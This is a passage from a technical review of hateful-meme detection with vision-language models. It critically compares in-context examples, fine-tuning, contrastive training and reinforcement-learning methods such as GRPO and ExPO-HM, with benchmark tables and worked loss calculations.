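| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), F1 | 46.4 → 52.2 | 51.7 → 56.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B), accuracy | 53.9 → 53.0 | 63.1 → 67.1 | 57.8 → 55.4 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B), F1 | 21.8 → 51.6 | 36.3 → 44.9 | 53.3 → 54.3 |
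| Qwen2-VL (7B), accuracy | 55.5 → 55.6 | 63.4 → 64.4 | 65.3 → 69.1 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B), F1 | 22.9 → 65.2 | 35.9 → 54.7 | 62.9 → 56.6 |

On Harm-P, the larger Qwen2-VL's F1 nearly tripled while its accuracy stayed the same. Mei and colleagues attribute such gains to a better balance between precision and recall, which is correct but makes the result sound more encouraging than it is. Without examples, the model flagged about 24 of the 182 harmful memes and almost none of the 173 harmless ones. With four examples, it flagged about 148 harmful memes and 123 harmless ones, or about three quarters of the whole set. A program that called every meme harmful would have an F1 of 67.8, higher than the model's 65.2.

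On MultiOFF, LLaVA called every meme offensive. Its accuracy of 38.9% and F1 of 56.0 are exactly what a model would score by doing so if 58 of the 149 test memes are offensive. (Mei and colleagues list class sizes of 58 and 91, one meme away from the usual split, but seem to have swapped the labels.) LLaVA's F1 rose by four points because it had stopped distinguishing between the memes.

Two results do suggest better recognition. On HarMeme, AUROC rose for all three models, by almost seven points for the larger Qwen2-VL. The examples may have conveyed some of the annotators' standard, since HarMeme's broad notion of harm is hard to guess from the word "harmful" and written guidelines also helped most on this dataset. On PrideMM, the larger Qwen2-VL flagged fewer memes, losing about 47 correct flags but also 66 of its 78 false alarms. Without an AUROC for PrideMM, it's hard to be sure that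 this reflects better ranking.

When Mei and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt, performance didn't consistently improve over the prompt without examples and sometimes got worse. In contrast, a simple vote among the most similar labelled memes kept improving as more memes were included, up to about 20.

### Choosing the examples

Random examples may have little to do with the meme being judged. A meme about immigration probably won't help a model judge one about disability. Van and Wu instead choose examples that resemble the new meme. They use CLIP's image encoder to find the labelled memes whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new meme's, and take an equal number from each class.

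*Bridging Modalities* (Hee, Kumaresan and Lee, 2024) tested whether it matters how similar the examples are to the meme being judged. It used two text-only language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which read the meme's text and an automatic caption of its picture. The examples were either posts from Latent Hatred, a dataset of hateful and harmless text, or memes from the Hateful Memes training set. The researchers chose them at random or with one of two search formulas that measure how many words two texts share, giving more weight to rare words. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over prompts with 4, 8 and 16 examples. "Similar" refers to examples chosen with BM-25, the better of the two formulas on the text posts.

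| Model and test set | No examples | Random posts | Similar posts | Random memes | Similar memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Hateful Memes | 59.4 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, Hateful Memes | 60.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MAMI | 56.8 | 61.6 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, MAMI | 57.4 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 66.3 |

Similar posts did better than random ones in all four rows. Part of the gain on MAMI may come from a change in Mistral's threshold, because without examples it gave the same answer to about 84% of those memes. That explanation works less well for Hateful Memes. Replacing four random posts with four similar ones raised the share of memes given Mistral's rarer answer only from about 38% to about 44%, but accuracy rose from 61.8% to 65.8%. This is decent evidence that relevant examples can improve the judgments themselves, although the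 gain is only 20 more correct verdicts out of 500.

Text posts worked better as examples than memes did, even when the example memes came from the same dataset as the test memes. Hee and colleagues suggest that the automatic captions lose too much of the picture and that Latent Hatred covers more topics. Another possible explanation is benign confounders, where the closest match to a hateful meme is a harmless one with the same caption and a different picture, so a model that copies its label would be wrong. The evidence for this is mixed, since on Hateful Memes Mistral did slightly worse with similar memes than with random ones, but Qwen2 did better.

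Examples can also create false alarms. Hee and colleagues found that models sometimes began to flag neutral memes after seeing examples with derogatory language about sensitive topics.

People can choose the examples too, as native speakers did in the cross-cultural study by Wang, Ren and colleagues. Some of the gains in that study can't be explained by a model becoming more willing to call any meme hateful. On Arabic memes with an English prompt, Llama 4 Maverick missed 36% of the hateful ones when given examples, down from 61% without them, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 8%. However, the error rates suggest that the test set contained only about 28 hateful Arabic memes, so the difference is about seven memes. The study also used only one pair of example memes per language, and a different pair might have worked better or worse.

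Chowdhury and colleagues found smaller effects when they added three examples with justifications and tested on a balanced set of 500 memes. GPT-4o mini caught 57% of the hateful memes, up from 51%, and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, up from 23%. Qwen2-7B's results hardly changed. The figures for the other two models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, are hard to use because the published precision and recall are inconsistent with each other.

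In the same study, examples seem to have made LLaVA-7B misjudge a meme about the Holocaust. Without examples, the model recognised Nazi soldiers in the meme and called it hateful, but with them it described a black-and-white photo of people who weren't doing anything hateful and called the meme harmless. (The paper's text reverses these results at one point, but the printed outputs are clear.) Chowdhury and colleagues think the model relied on the examples, none of which involved historical imagery, and disregarded what it already knew. They call this example-induced bias. Their explanation is plausible, but it concerns only one meme.

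### Multi-image training, model size and label bias

Lin and colleagues suspected that LLaVA did badly with examples mainly because it had little training on prompts with several images. This probably partly explains the result, since they had to modify LLaVA's code to make it accept more than one image. But they also tested Qwen2-VL, which they chose because its training had prepared it for in-context learning, and it also got worse with examples. Hee and colleagues' models processed no images, and random examples still helped them little on Hateful Memes.

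Newer models can make good use of many images, at least on simpler tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 examples of tasks such as counting an animal's legs or naming the shape of a road sign. Some of the pictures contradicted what a model would expect, such as a peacock with three legs. The researchers drew the examples at random, balanced the labels where possible and used ten different sets for each number of examples, so their results don't depend on a single draw. With 16 examples, five models of about 30 billion parameters improved by 10 to 30 points. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters gained 27 points on the contradictory pictures and only 3 on the normal ones. This suggests the examples did more than teach it the answer format, which should have helped with both kinds of picture.

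The smaller versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained much less from the examples. Small models' results hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the labels on the examples, which suggests that these models barely used the content. The experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so their poor results may be due more to the models' size than to anything about memes.

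The labels in the prompt can also bias a model, whatever the examples contain. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) summarises the known biases in text models, including preferences for the most frequent label among the examples (majority-label bias), the label that comes last (recency bias) and words that are common in general. The order of the examples also matters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering them changed accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15 points in either direction.

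Majority-label bias also affects models that read images. *BiasICL* (2025) tested several of them on medical images, keeping the number of examples fixed while raising the share with a positive label, such as a malignant skin lesion. The rate of positive answers rose almost linearly with that share. A yes/no prompt with three or five examples can't contain equal numbers of each label, so this bias could have caused some of the swings on GOAT-Bench.

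It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-VL gave every post the same answer on sarcasm with two examples, and Lin and colleagues' two-example prompt has one "Yes" and one "No". Recency doesn't fit well either, because the "No" comes last in that prompt, which should make a model answer "No" more often on every task. LLaVA did flag far fewer memes as hateful, 50 instead of 622, but it flagged far more as harmful, about 620 of 1,063 instead of 346. The particular memes in the prompt, or how LLaVA understood each adjective, must have mattered too. Lin and colleagues used one fixed selection of memes, so their results can't separate the effect of adding an example from the effect of the meme chosen.

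A few labelled memes can also be used outside the prompt. Cao, Lee and Jiang (2024), in *Modularized Networks for Few-shot Hateful Meme Detection*, first trained three add-on modules for a language model, one each for detecting hate speech, understanding memes and explaining hateful memes. They then used four labelled memes only to learn how much weight to give each module. This worked better than Flamingo with 32 examples in its prompt, and it avoids processing the examples again for every new meme. But Flamingo was a weak baseline by then. The new system's AUROC on Hateful Memes was 64.5, according to Mei and colleagues' comparison, while the larger Qwen2-VL reached 71.9 with no examples.

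It is unclear whether larger models would learn as much from memes as from pictures of three-legged peacocks. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that examples helped less when a model lacked the underlying visual skill. Understanding a meme can also require knowledge that no example supplies, such as who Anne Frank was. But the large models in the study did learn to ignore a strong expectation and look at the picture, and a model that flags a meme just because it contains the word "Jewish" needs to do something similar. There seem to be no published tests yet of how well a large 2026 model ranks new memes after seeing 16 or 32 labelled ones.

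## Instruction tuning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using inputs paired with the desired answers, so that the model gives those answers more readily. General instruction tuning uses many kinds of requests, such as describing a photo or answering a question about a chart, and mainly teaches the model to do what a user asks. Tuning on labelled memes asks the same question about thousands of memes and supplies the annotators' answers, so it can also teach the model what those annotators consider hateful.

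### Does general instruction tuning help?

Lin and colleagues conclude from GOAT-Bench that instruction tuning makes models more accurate on abusive memes. The best open models they tested, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, had both gone through it. GPT-4V, which performed best overall, had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. Lin and colleagues think both techniques improve accuracy by bringing models closer to human values.

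The models differ in too many other ways to support this conclusion. The open ones have between 7 and 17 billion parameters, and their developers used different language models and training data. Eight of the ten open models in the first round had instruction tuning, and their overall macro-F1 ranged from 28.2 to 61.1, averaging 51.7. OpenFlamingo, which had none, scored 50.1. LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.1 with 13 billion parameters but only 46.6 with 7 billion, although both versions had the same kind of instruction tuning.

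One pair of models comes closer to a fair test, because the developers of MMGPT made it by instruction-tuning OpenFlamingo. MMGPT's overall macro-F1 was 28.2, which is 22 points below OpenFlamingo's. But OpenFlamingo was itself close to chance, since tossing a coin for every meme would also score about 50. On the hatefulness task, OpenFlamingo's scores imply that it flagged 28% of the hateful memes and 23% of the harmless ones. MMGPT's scores on that task, 37.5% accuracy and 27.3 macro-F1, are what a model gets by calling all 2,000 memes hateful. The tuning seems to have replaced nearly random answers with the same answer for every meme. Results from two weak early models can't settle whether instruction tuning helps in general, but they are evidence against the idea that it reliably improves safety judgments.

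### How tuning on labelled memes works

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, the later version of their *Improved Fine-Tuning* paper, train the model to produce one word, "hateful" or "benign". For each training meme, the loss is

loss = −log p(correct word | image, text)

If a meme is hateful and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.30, the loss is 1.20. If training raises that probability to 0.80, the loss drops to 0.22. The training program goes through the memes in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss. The loss doesn't depend on why the model gives the right answer, so the model may learn to understand the insult, or it may learn that certain words are common in hateful captions.

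Researchers usually fine-tune these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each large weight matrix, made by multiplying two much thinner matrices. Mei and colleagues found that LoRA worked significantly better on memes than changing all the weights. They estimated that training one of their models takes under four hours on a single consumer graphics card and costs less than a dollar.

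### GOAT-Bench's training experiment

Lin and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They trained it to produce either the label alone or, in a method they call SelfAlign, the label plus a rationale that LLaVA had written itself, so no human had to write explanations. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each meme with its correct label and asked it to explain, without naming the label, how someone would arrive at it.

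The table gives macro-F1 on each task.

| Task | Untrained | Labels only | SelfAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 52.6 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Misogyny | 33.5 | 65.1 | 74.7 |
| Offensiveness | 55.8 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Sarcasm | 33.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Harmfulness | 58.0 | 71.5 | 65.4 |
| Overall | 46.6 | 60.7 | 64.3 |

Nearly all of the overall gain of 14 or 18 points comes from two of the five tasks, sarcasm and misogyny. On both, the untrained model had 50.0% accuracy and gave practically every item the same answer, so almost any balanced set of answers would have raised its macro-F1 a lot. With labels only, the changes on the other three tasks roughly cancel out.

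Training seems to have done more for misogyny detection than stop the model from giving the same answer repeatedly, because a better threshold alone would probably not have produced the whole gain. Mei and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.6 for the same untrained model on MAMI, the source of these memes. If the scores again follow bell curves, the best threshold would give about 63% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for training on labels and 75.1% for SelfAlign. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ between the two studies.

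The results for hatefulness are less encouraging. Training on labels only raised accuracy from 52.8% to 63.5%, but macro-F1 by one point. The untrained model flagged more than 1,100 of the 2,000 memes. After training, it flagged about 330, of which 175 were hateful and 155 harmless. It missed more than three quarters of the hateful memes, and its accuracy was one point higher than if it had flagged nothing.

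Training on labels made the model worse at judging offensiveness. Based on its scores, it most likely called about 670 of the 743 memes offensive, including 384 of the 438 harmless ones. So after the same training, the model rarely labeled memes hateful but usually labeled them offensive.

Offensiveness may have been the one task to get worse because it had no training memes. Lin and colleagues give the total as 2,000 training memes, but they also say that each of the five tasks had 500, which makes 2,500. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that only four tasks had training memes. Offensiveness could be the task left out, because GOAT-Bench already uses all 743 MultiOFF memes for testing, which leaves none from that dataset to train on.

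SelfAlign beat training on labels alone by 3.6 points overall. It scored higher on misogyny, lowered the offensiveness score much less, and scored six points worse on harmfulness. The label seems to come before the rationale in the training answers, so the model can't use the rationale to reach its verdict at test time. Any benefit must come from what the model learned by being trained to write rationales. Other researchers have since used written explanations to prepare models for reinforcement learning.

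Lin and colleagues argue that giving the model the correct label filters out invalid rationales. This does rule out rationales for the wrong label, but the model can still make up a reason for the right one. For example, LLaVA might justify labeling a meme hateful by pointing to a rude word and miss the actual insult. The scores can't show how often this happened.

### Training on thousands of memes

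Mei and colleagues trained three models on far more data, separately on each of six datasets, and tested each trained model on new memes from the same dataset. Each cell shows the result without training, then after fine-tuning on labels. The first three columns show AUROC and the last three show accuracy.

| Model | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI | Harm-P | MultiOFF | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
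| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 63.7 → 85.2 | 71.4 → 91.4 | 67.6 → 86.0 | 61.6 → 82.8 | 59.6 → 67.8 | 63.4 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 64.8 → 84.0 | 61.1 → 90.2 | 67.2 → 77.7 | 53.9 → 80.3 | 63.1 → 66.4 | 57.8 → 73.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 71.9 → 86.3 | 64.8 → 91.8 | 76.2 → 82.6 | 55.5 → 85.9 | 63.4 → 67.8 | 65.3 → 75.1 |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC in all nine comparisons, by an average of 18.5 points. Putting four labelled examples in the prompt had raised it by an average of 0.1 points for the same models on the same datasets. The fine-tuned models were therefore better at ranking memes from the dataset they trained on.

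The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with GOAT-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 gained 21 points of AUROC on Hateful Memes after training on 8,500 memes, while Lin and colleagues had 500 for that task and mixed them with memes for other tasks. The result on MultiOFF, which has only 445 training memes, is consistent with this. The larger Qwen2-VL gained about four points, which means it classified six or seven more memes correctly out of 149.

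Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes lowered the smaller Qwen2-VL's score on GQA, a general test of questions about pictures, from 60.4 to 57.0, and its scores on two other general tests by about a point or less. The fine-tuned models were also sensitive to image noise. When Mei and colleagues scattered black and white pixels over the test images, which a person could still easily recognise, the larger Qwen2-VL's AUROC on Hateful Memes fell from 86.3 to 80.5.

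### Much smaller classifiers do about as well

Classifiers built on CLIP are an alternative to fine-tuned LMMs. They can't follow instructions or explain their decisions, but they are far smaller. Mei and colleagues compared the two on the same six datasets. The first three columns again show AUROC, and the last three show accuracy.

| Trained model | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI | Harm-P | MultiOFF | PrideMM |
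|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 79.8 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 62.4 | 72.4 |
| HateCLIPper | 85.5 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| RGCL | 87.0 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B), labels only | 86.3 | 91.8 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B), RA-HMD | 91.1 | 93.2 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 71.1 | 78.1 |

HateCLIPper combines CLIP's image and text vectors, and RGCL adds another form of training to it. RGCL matched or beat the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on every dataset except MultiOFF, where it trailed by about one meme. On Hateful Memes, RGCL also scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned 80-billion-parameter Flamingo, which is about 200 times the size of RGCL and had an AUROC of 86.6.

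Ordinary fine-tuning on labels therefore gives large models little advantage over small classifiers on these tests, whatever the large models know about history and culture. RA-HMD, in the last row, does outperform the small classifiers, partly by using RGCL's training method.

### Separating memes that look almost the same

*Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGCL to deal with benign confounders, which are harmless memes that share either the caption or the picture of a hateful one. A classifier turns each meme into a vector and tends to give memes with similar vectors the same verdict. Because a hateful meme and its confounder overlap, their vectors end up close together. Mei and colleagues found that HateCLIPper gave one such pair very similar vectors and classified the hateful meme as benign.

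Contrastive training pushes such pairs apart. For each training meme, the program searches the training set for two others. One is the most similar meme with the same label, and the other is the most similar meme with the opposite label, often a confounder. In the version that Mei and colleagues later used with LMMs, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the training meme and the one with the same label, and s⁻ is its similarity to the one with the opposite label. Take the skunk meme, and suppose its vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the harmless roses meme and 0.6 to another insulting meme. The loss is 0.85. If training changes those similarities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.37.

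The choice of opposite-label memes for contrastive training seems to matter. Lippe and colleagues chose them at random and got worse results, perhaps because a random harmless meme is usually so different from a hateful one that the model learns little from telling them apart. RGCL used the closest opposite-label memes and raised HateCLIPper's AUROC on Hateful Memes from 85.5 to 87.0 and its accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%.

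RA-HMD (Retrieval-Augmented Hateful Meme Detection) adapts this to LMMs in two stages. Mei and colleagues attach a small classifier to the LMM's last hidden-state vector and first train the two together on the labels. They then freeze the LMM and train only the added parts, using both the labels and the contrastive loss.

They also tested each stage alone with the larger Qwen2-VL. These are the AUROC scores on two datasets:

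| Training of Qwen2-VL (7B) | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on labels | 86.3 | 91.8 |
| RA-HMD, first stage only | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| RA-HMD, second stage only | 84.4 | 90.1 |
| RA-HMD, both stages | 91.1 | 93.2 |

On Hateful Memes, most of RA-HMD's lead over ordinary fine-tuning comes from training with the added classifier, and the contrastive stage adds about one point. These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't show how many confounder pairs the contrastive stage fixed.

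The most surprising result is in the row for the second stage alone, where a small classifier trained on the LMM's internal vector came within two points of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the LMM's own weights never changed. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL evidently had most of the information needed to rank these memes but didn't use it when it answered in words. The classifier still needed thousands of labels to learn which parts of the vector mattered, and HateCLIPper gets similar scores from CLIP's vectors, so the result doesn't show that Qwen2-VL had already identified which memes were hateful. It suggests instead that a good part of what fine-tuning teaches is how the annotators use the word "hateful".

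In *Contrastive Instruction Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Model for Hateful Meme Classification*, Hee, Gao and colleagues (2025) add contrastive training to instruction tuning. Their method, InstructMemeCL, trains a large multimodal model (LMM) on memes with similar pictures or text so that it focuses on the small differences in meaning that make one hateful and the other harmless. They report better accuracy and AUROC than conventional language models and LMMs on three public datasets.

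### MemeLens, one model for many datasets

Mei and colleagues train each of their models on one dataset at a time. *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single model on 38 datasets covering 20 tasks and nine languages. The tasks include hate, misogyny, propaganda, sarcasm and metaphor. The 38 datasets come from about 15 collections, because the paper counts each combination of source, task and language separately. MAMI, for example, appears five times, once for misogyny in general and once for each of its four forms. The datasets contain 178,000 training items and 40,000 test items in total.

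The team started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They wrote one instruction for each dataset and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro paraphrase it about 20 times, which should keep the model from depending on one wording. Given the correct label, GPT-4.1 also wrote an explanation of about 100 words for each item, much as LLaVA had done for SelfAlign. They trained the model first on labels alone, then on labels followed by explanations.

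Across all 38 entries, MemeLens had an average macro-F1 of 62.5. Without examples, Qwen3-VL scored 48.2 without fine-tuning and GPT-4.1 scored 53.3. A fairer comparison is with copies of Qwen3-VL that the team fine-tuned separately on each dataset, which averaged about 58.

Scores on hate and harm improved less than those on most other subjects. For the group of tasks that covers hateful, harmful, offensive, toxic and abusive memes, macro-F1 was 52 without training, 57 with separate models and 61 with MemeLens. For misogyny and related tasks, it was 61, 69 and 77. Shahroor and colleagues also report a rise from 30 to 63 on humour and sarcasm, but their scores for the individual datasets average only 46, about the same as the separate models.

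MemeLens beat the separate models on seven of the 12 entries labelled for hate or harm and lost on the other five. Its biggest win was 37 points, on a set of Islamophobic memes. The separate model for that set had trained on only 515 memes, and its scores are what it would get by giving every test meme the same answer. Training on all the datasets together seems to protect against this kind of failure when a dataset is small.

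The next biggest gains, 20 points on Spanish memes and 13 on Chinese ones, are harder to trust. Both sets come from Multi3Hate's translated memes, and each has only 61 test memes. MemeLens may also have trained on English versions of the Spanish test memes, which the separate Spanish model did not.

The two approaches differ in more than the number of datasets. The separate models used a classification layer instead of answering in words, and they were trained with different settings and without explanations. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap of about five points.

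Shahroor and colleagues say that MemeLens performs about as well as the best earlier specialised systems. Their accuracy comparison is loose, because several differences have the wrong sign and five of the nine earlier scores come from models with no training on the dataset. The comparison is clearer on Hateful Memes, where MemeLens classified 79.8% of the 2,000 unseen test memes correctly, compared with 76.0% for the separately trained Qwen3-VL and 76.85% for GPT-4o with Van and Wu's definition-guided prompt. With training, a model with 8 billion parameters got about 59 more memes right than GPT-4o. But training on Hateful Memes alone didn't produce a good general judge of memes. A Qwen3 model trained only on that dataset averaged 49.5 across the whole collection, about one point more than Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning.

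## Training models to reason about hate by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on labels teaches a model to give a verdict directly, but a moderator may also need to know whom a meme attacks and how. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei and colleagues found that making a model explain the meme before giving its verdict lowered accuracy, even after training. Their label-trained Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 75.0 on Hateful Memes when it answered directly and 74.5 when it explained first. The drop was larger on MAMI, from 78.1 to 72.8, and on PrideMM, from 75.6 to 68.3. The 3-billion-parameter version's score on Hateful Memes fell by almost ten points.

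One likely reason is that these models had practised giving labels but not writing explanations. Yet the model did even worse when Mei and colleagues fine-tuned it on explanations it had written itself, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict.

Reinforcement learning goes further. The model keeps writing new answers during training, and a program rewards the ones that turn out well.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

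Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for training models on mathematics. For each training meme, the model writes several answers, each with an explanation and a verdict. A program gives each answer a reward r and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

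Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much a single step can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Take the hateful version of the meme about a truck that comes with a dishwasher. Suppose the model writes these four (invented) answers, and a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

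| Answer | Explanation | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The caption calls the woman a dishwasher | Hateful | 1 | +1 |
| B | The caption insults truck drivers | Hateful | 1 | +1 |
| C | The caption advertises a truck with a kitchen | Harmless | 0 | −1 |
| D | The caption calls the woman a dishwasher, but only as a joke | Harmless | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Answers A and B get the same advantage, although B explains the meme incorrectly. Answer D identifies the insult but gets the same penalty as C, which does not.

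Good explanations should lead to the right verdict more often than bad ones, so over thousands of memes, training should still favor them somewhat. But the signal is weak, because a guess is right about half the time. If all four verdicts on a meme agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that meme.

A model trained by GRPO with this kind of reward, plus a point for following the format, scored 74.5 on Hateful Memes. That was no better than a label-trained model that gave an explanation at test time, and slightly worse than one that answered directly.

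### ExPO-HM

Mei and colleagues modelled ExPO-HM (Explain-then-Detect Policy Optimization for Hateful Memes) on the training of human moderators, who study a rulebook and practise naming violations before they work alone. ExPO-HM changes plain GRPO in three ways.

The first change is to the warm-up, the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A person turns each dataset's annotation guidelines into a short policy manual. For Hateful Memes, the manual defines seven types of attack, such as dehumanising a group or calling for its exclusion, and five protected categories. The model is given the manual with each meme and learns to name the type of attack or the protected category, without any written explanations at this stage.

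GRPO then starts with these fine-grained labels. For the first half of training, the model has to explain a meme and name the attack or target. For the second half, fine-grained questions alternate with an equal number of yes/no questions. A lucky guess is much less likely with seven attack types than on a yes/no question, and the reward gives partial credit when a meme has several labels. Other schedules worked about as well, as long as the fine-grained questions came first.

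The last change is a bonus based on conditional decision entropy, which measures how unsure the model is of its verdict once it has written its explanation. If p(d) is the probability of each possible verdict d at that point, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99 and "harmless" 0.01, the entropy is 0.08. At 0.60 and 0.40, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two verdicts.

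A right verdict earns a bonus of 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1, and the bonus shrinks to nothing as the entropy rises to 0.5. A wrong verdict costs 0.05 if the entropy is at most 0.1, but earns up to 0.2 if the model was unsure. Suppose the model was 99% sure of its verdict in answers A and C above, and 60% sure in B and D:

| Answer | Verdict | Entropy | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
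| A | Right | 0.08 | 1.20 | +1.17 |
| B | Right | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.79 |
| C | Wrong | 0.08 | −0.05 | −1.21 |
| D | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.20 | −0.74 |

The bonus now favours the answers that explain the insult correctly, but only because the example assumes that the model gave its verdict a low probability after the bad explanation in answer B. The bonus depends on that probability and not on what the explanation contains. If the model had given its verdict a high probability after the bad explanation about truck drivers and a low one after the correct explanation, B would have beaten A.

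These are the macro-F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is an alternative to GRPO that learns from pairs of answers, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one.

| Training | Answers | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Directly | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| RA-HMD | Directly | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| Labels | After explaining | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
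| DPO | After explaining | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| Plain GRPO | After explaining | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM | After explaining | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

ExPO-HM clearly beats the other models that explain first, and it beats ordinary label training by three to six points. Its lead over RA-HMD, the retrieval-based method from the same group, is only about one point, which could easily be chance on a test set of 1,000 memes. The better argument for ExPO-HM is that it matches the best direct method while also explaining its answers.

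ExPO-HM is also much better at identifying the type of attack in a meme, with an F1 of 75.6 on Hateful Memes, compared with 61.2 for plain GRPO and 64.7 for direct label training. In one meme, a caption about the hardest part of a vegetable to eat appears with a picture of a wheelchair. The model trained with plain GRPO described this as harmless wordplay, while the ExPO-HM model identified "vegetable" as an insult to a disabled person. Both models still missed memes that needed several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge, such as one linking the September 11 attacks to immigration.

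### Which parts of ExPO-HM matter

Mei and colleagues added the three changes one at a time and measured the results on Hateful Memes:

| Training | Hateful or not | Type of attack | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Policy manual added to the warm-up | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Fine-grained questions moved first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| Entropy bonus added | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

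The manual helped most with naming the type of attack. Plain GRPO had already used the fine-grained labels, both in its warm-up and mixed at random with the yes/no questions, so the gain in the third row comes from the order of the questions. Asking the fine-grained questions first also raised the average length of answers to yes/no questions from 28 to 52 tokens. The entropy bonus improved the yes/no verdict more than the other two tasks.

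Another experiment kept the question order and the bonus but changed the warm-up. The table gives macro-F1 on the yes/no question, with the explanation always coming before the answer.

| Warm-up | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Yes/no labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Human-written explanations | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Fine-grained labels | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Fine-grained labels with the manual | 74.3 | 81.1 |

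Without a suitable warm-up, the question order and the bonus weren't enough to beat direct label training, which scored 75.0. Before GRPO, the yes/no warm-up did almost as well as any other, but GRPO didn't improve on it. Mei and colleagues think that models don't learn the concepts they need for their explanations from yes/no labels. The warm-up may also have made the model's sampled answers agree too often, leaving little for GRPO to compare.

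Three people per example compared the explanations from plain GRPO and ExPO-HM. They judged that the verdict followed from the explanation in 96% of plain GRPO's answers and all of ExPO-HM's. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, plain GRPO's explanations averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM's averaged 2.2. A score of 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits, and 3 means that light editing would be enough, so most of ExPO-HM's explanations probably aren't ready for a moderator to use.

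### CHIL, which grades the explanation itself

ExPO-HM's reward does not depend on what an explanation contains. Saha and colleagues tried to fix this with CHIL (Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning). After initial training on labels, the model writes eight answers per meme, each with a description of the picture and caption, an inference about what they mean together, and a verdict. A right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. An answer that omits any of these parts also gets −1.

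A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then grades the explanation from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- Does the inference connect a specific detail of the picture to specific words in the caption?
- Does each step rest on evidence that the model has described?
- Does the verdict follow from the inference?

The program divides the total by 9 to get a quality score q between 0 and 1. The full reward is 1 + 0.4q for a right verdict and −1 + 0.1q for a wrong one. A wrong verdict with the best explanation therefore gets only −0.9, far below any complete answer with the right verdict.

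The grader doesn't see the picture or the correct label. It only checks whether the text is internally consistent, which is a simple enough job for a small model. But without the picture, it can't catch invented details. If the model being trained describes a truck driver who isn't in the picture and builds a consistent argument on that, it can get a good grade.

Saha and colleagues compared CHIL with other ways of training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, testing each model on the dataset it was trained on. MuPHI is their set of memes in which the picture and caption are each harmless on its own. The scores are macro-F1.

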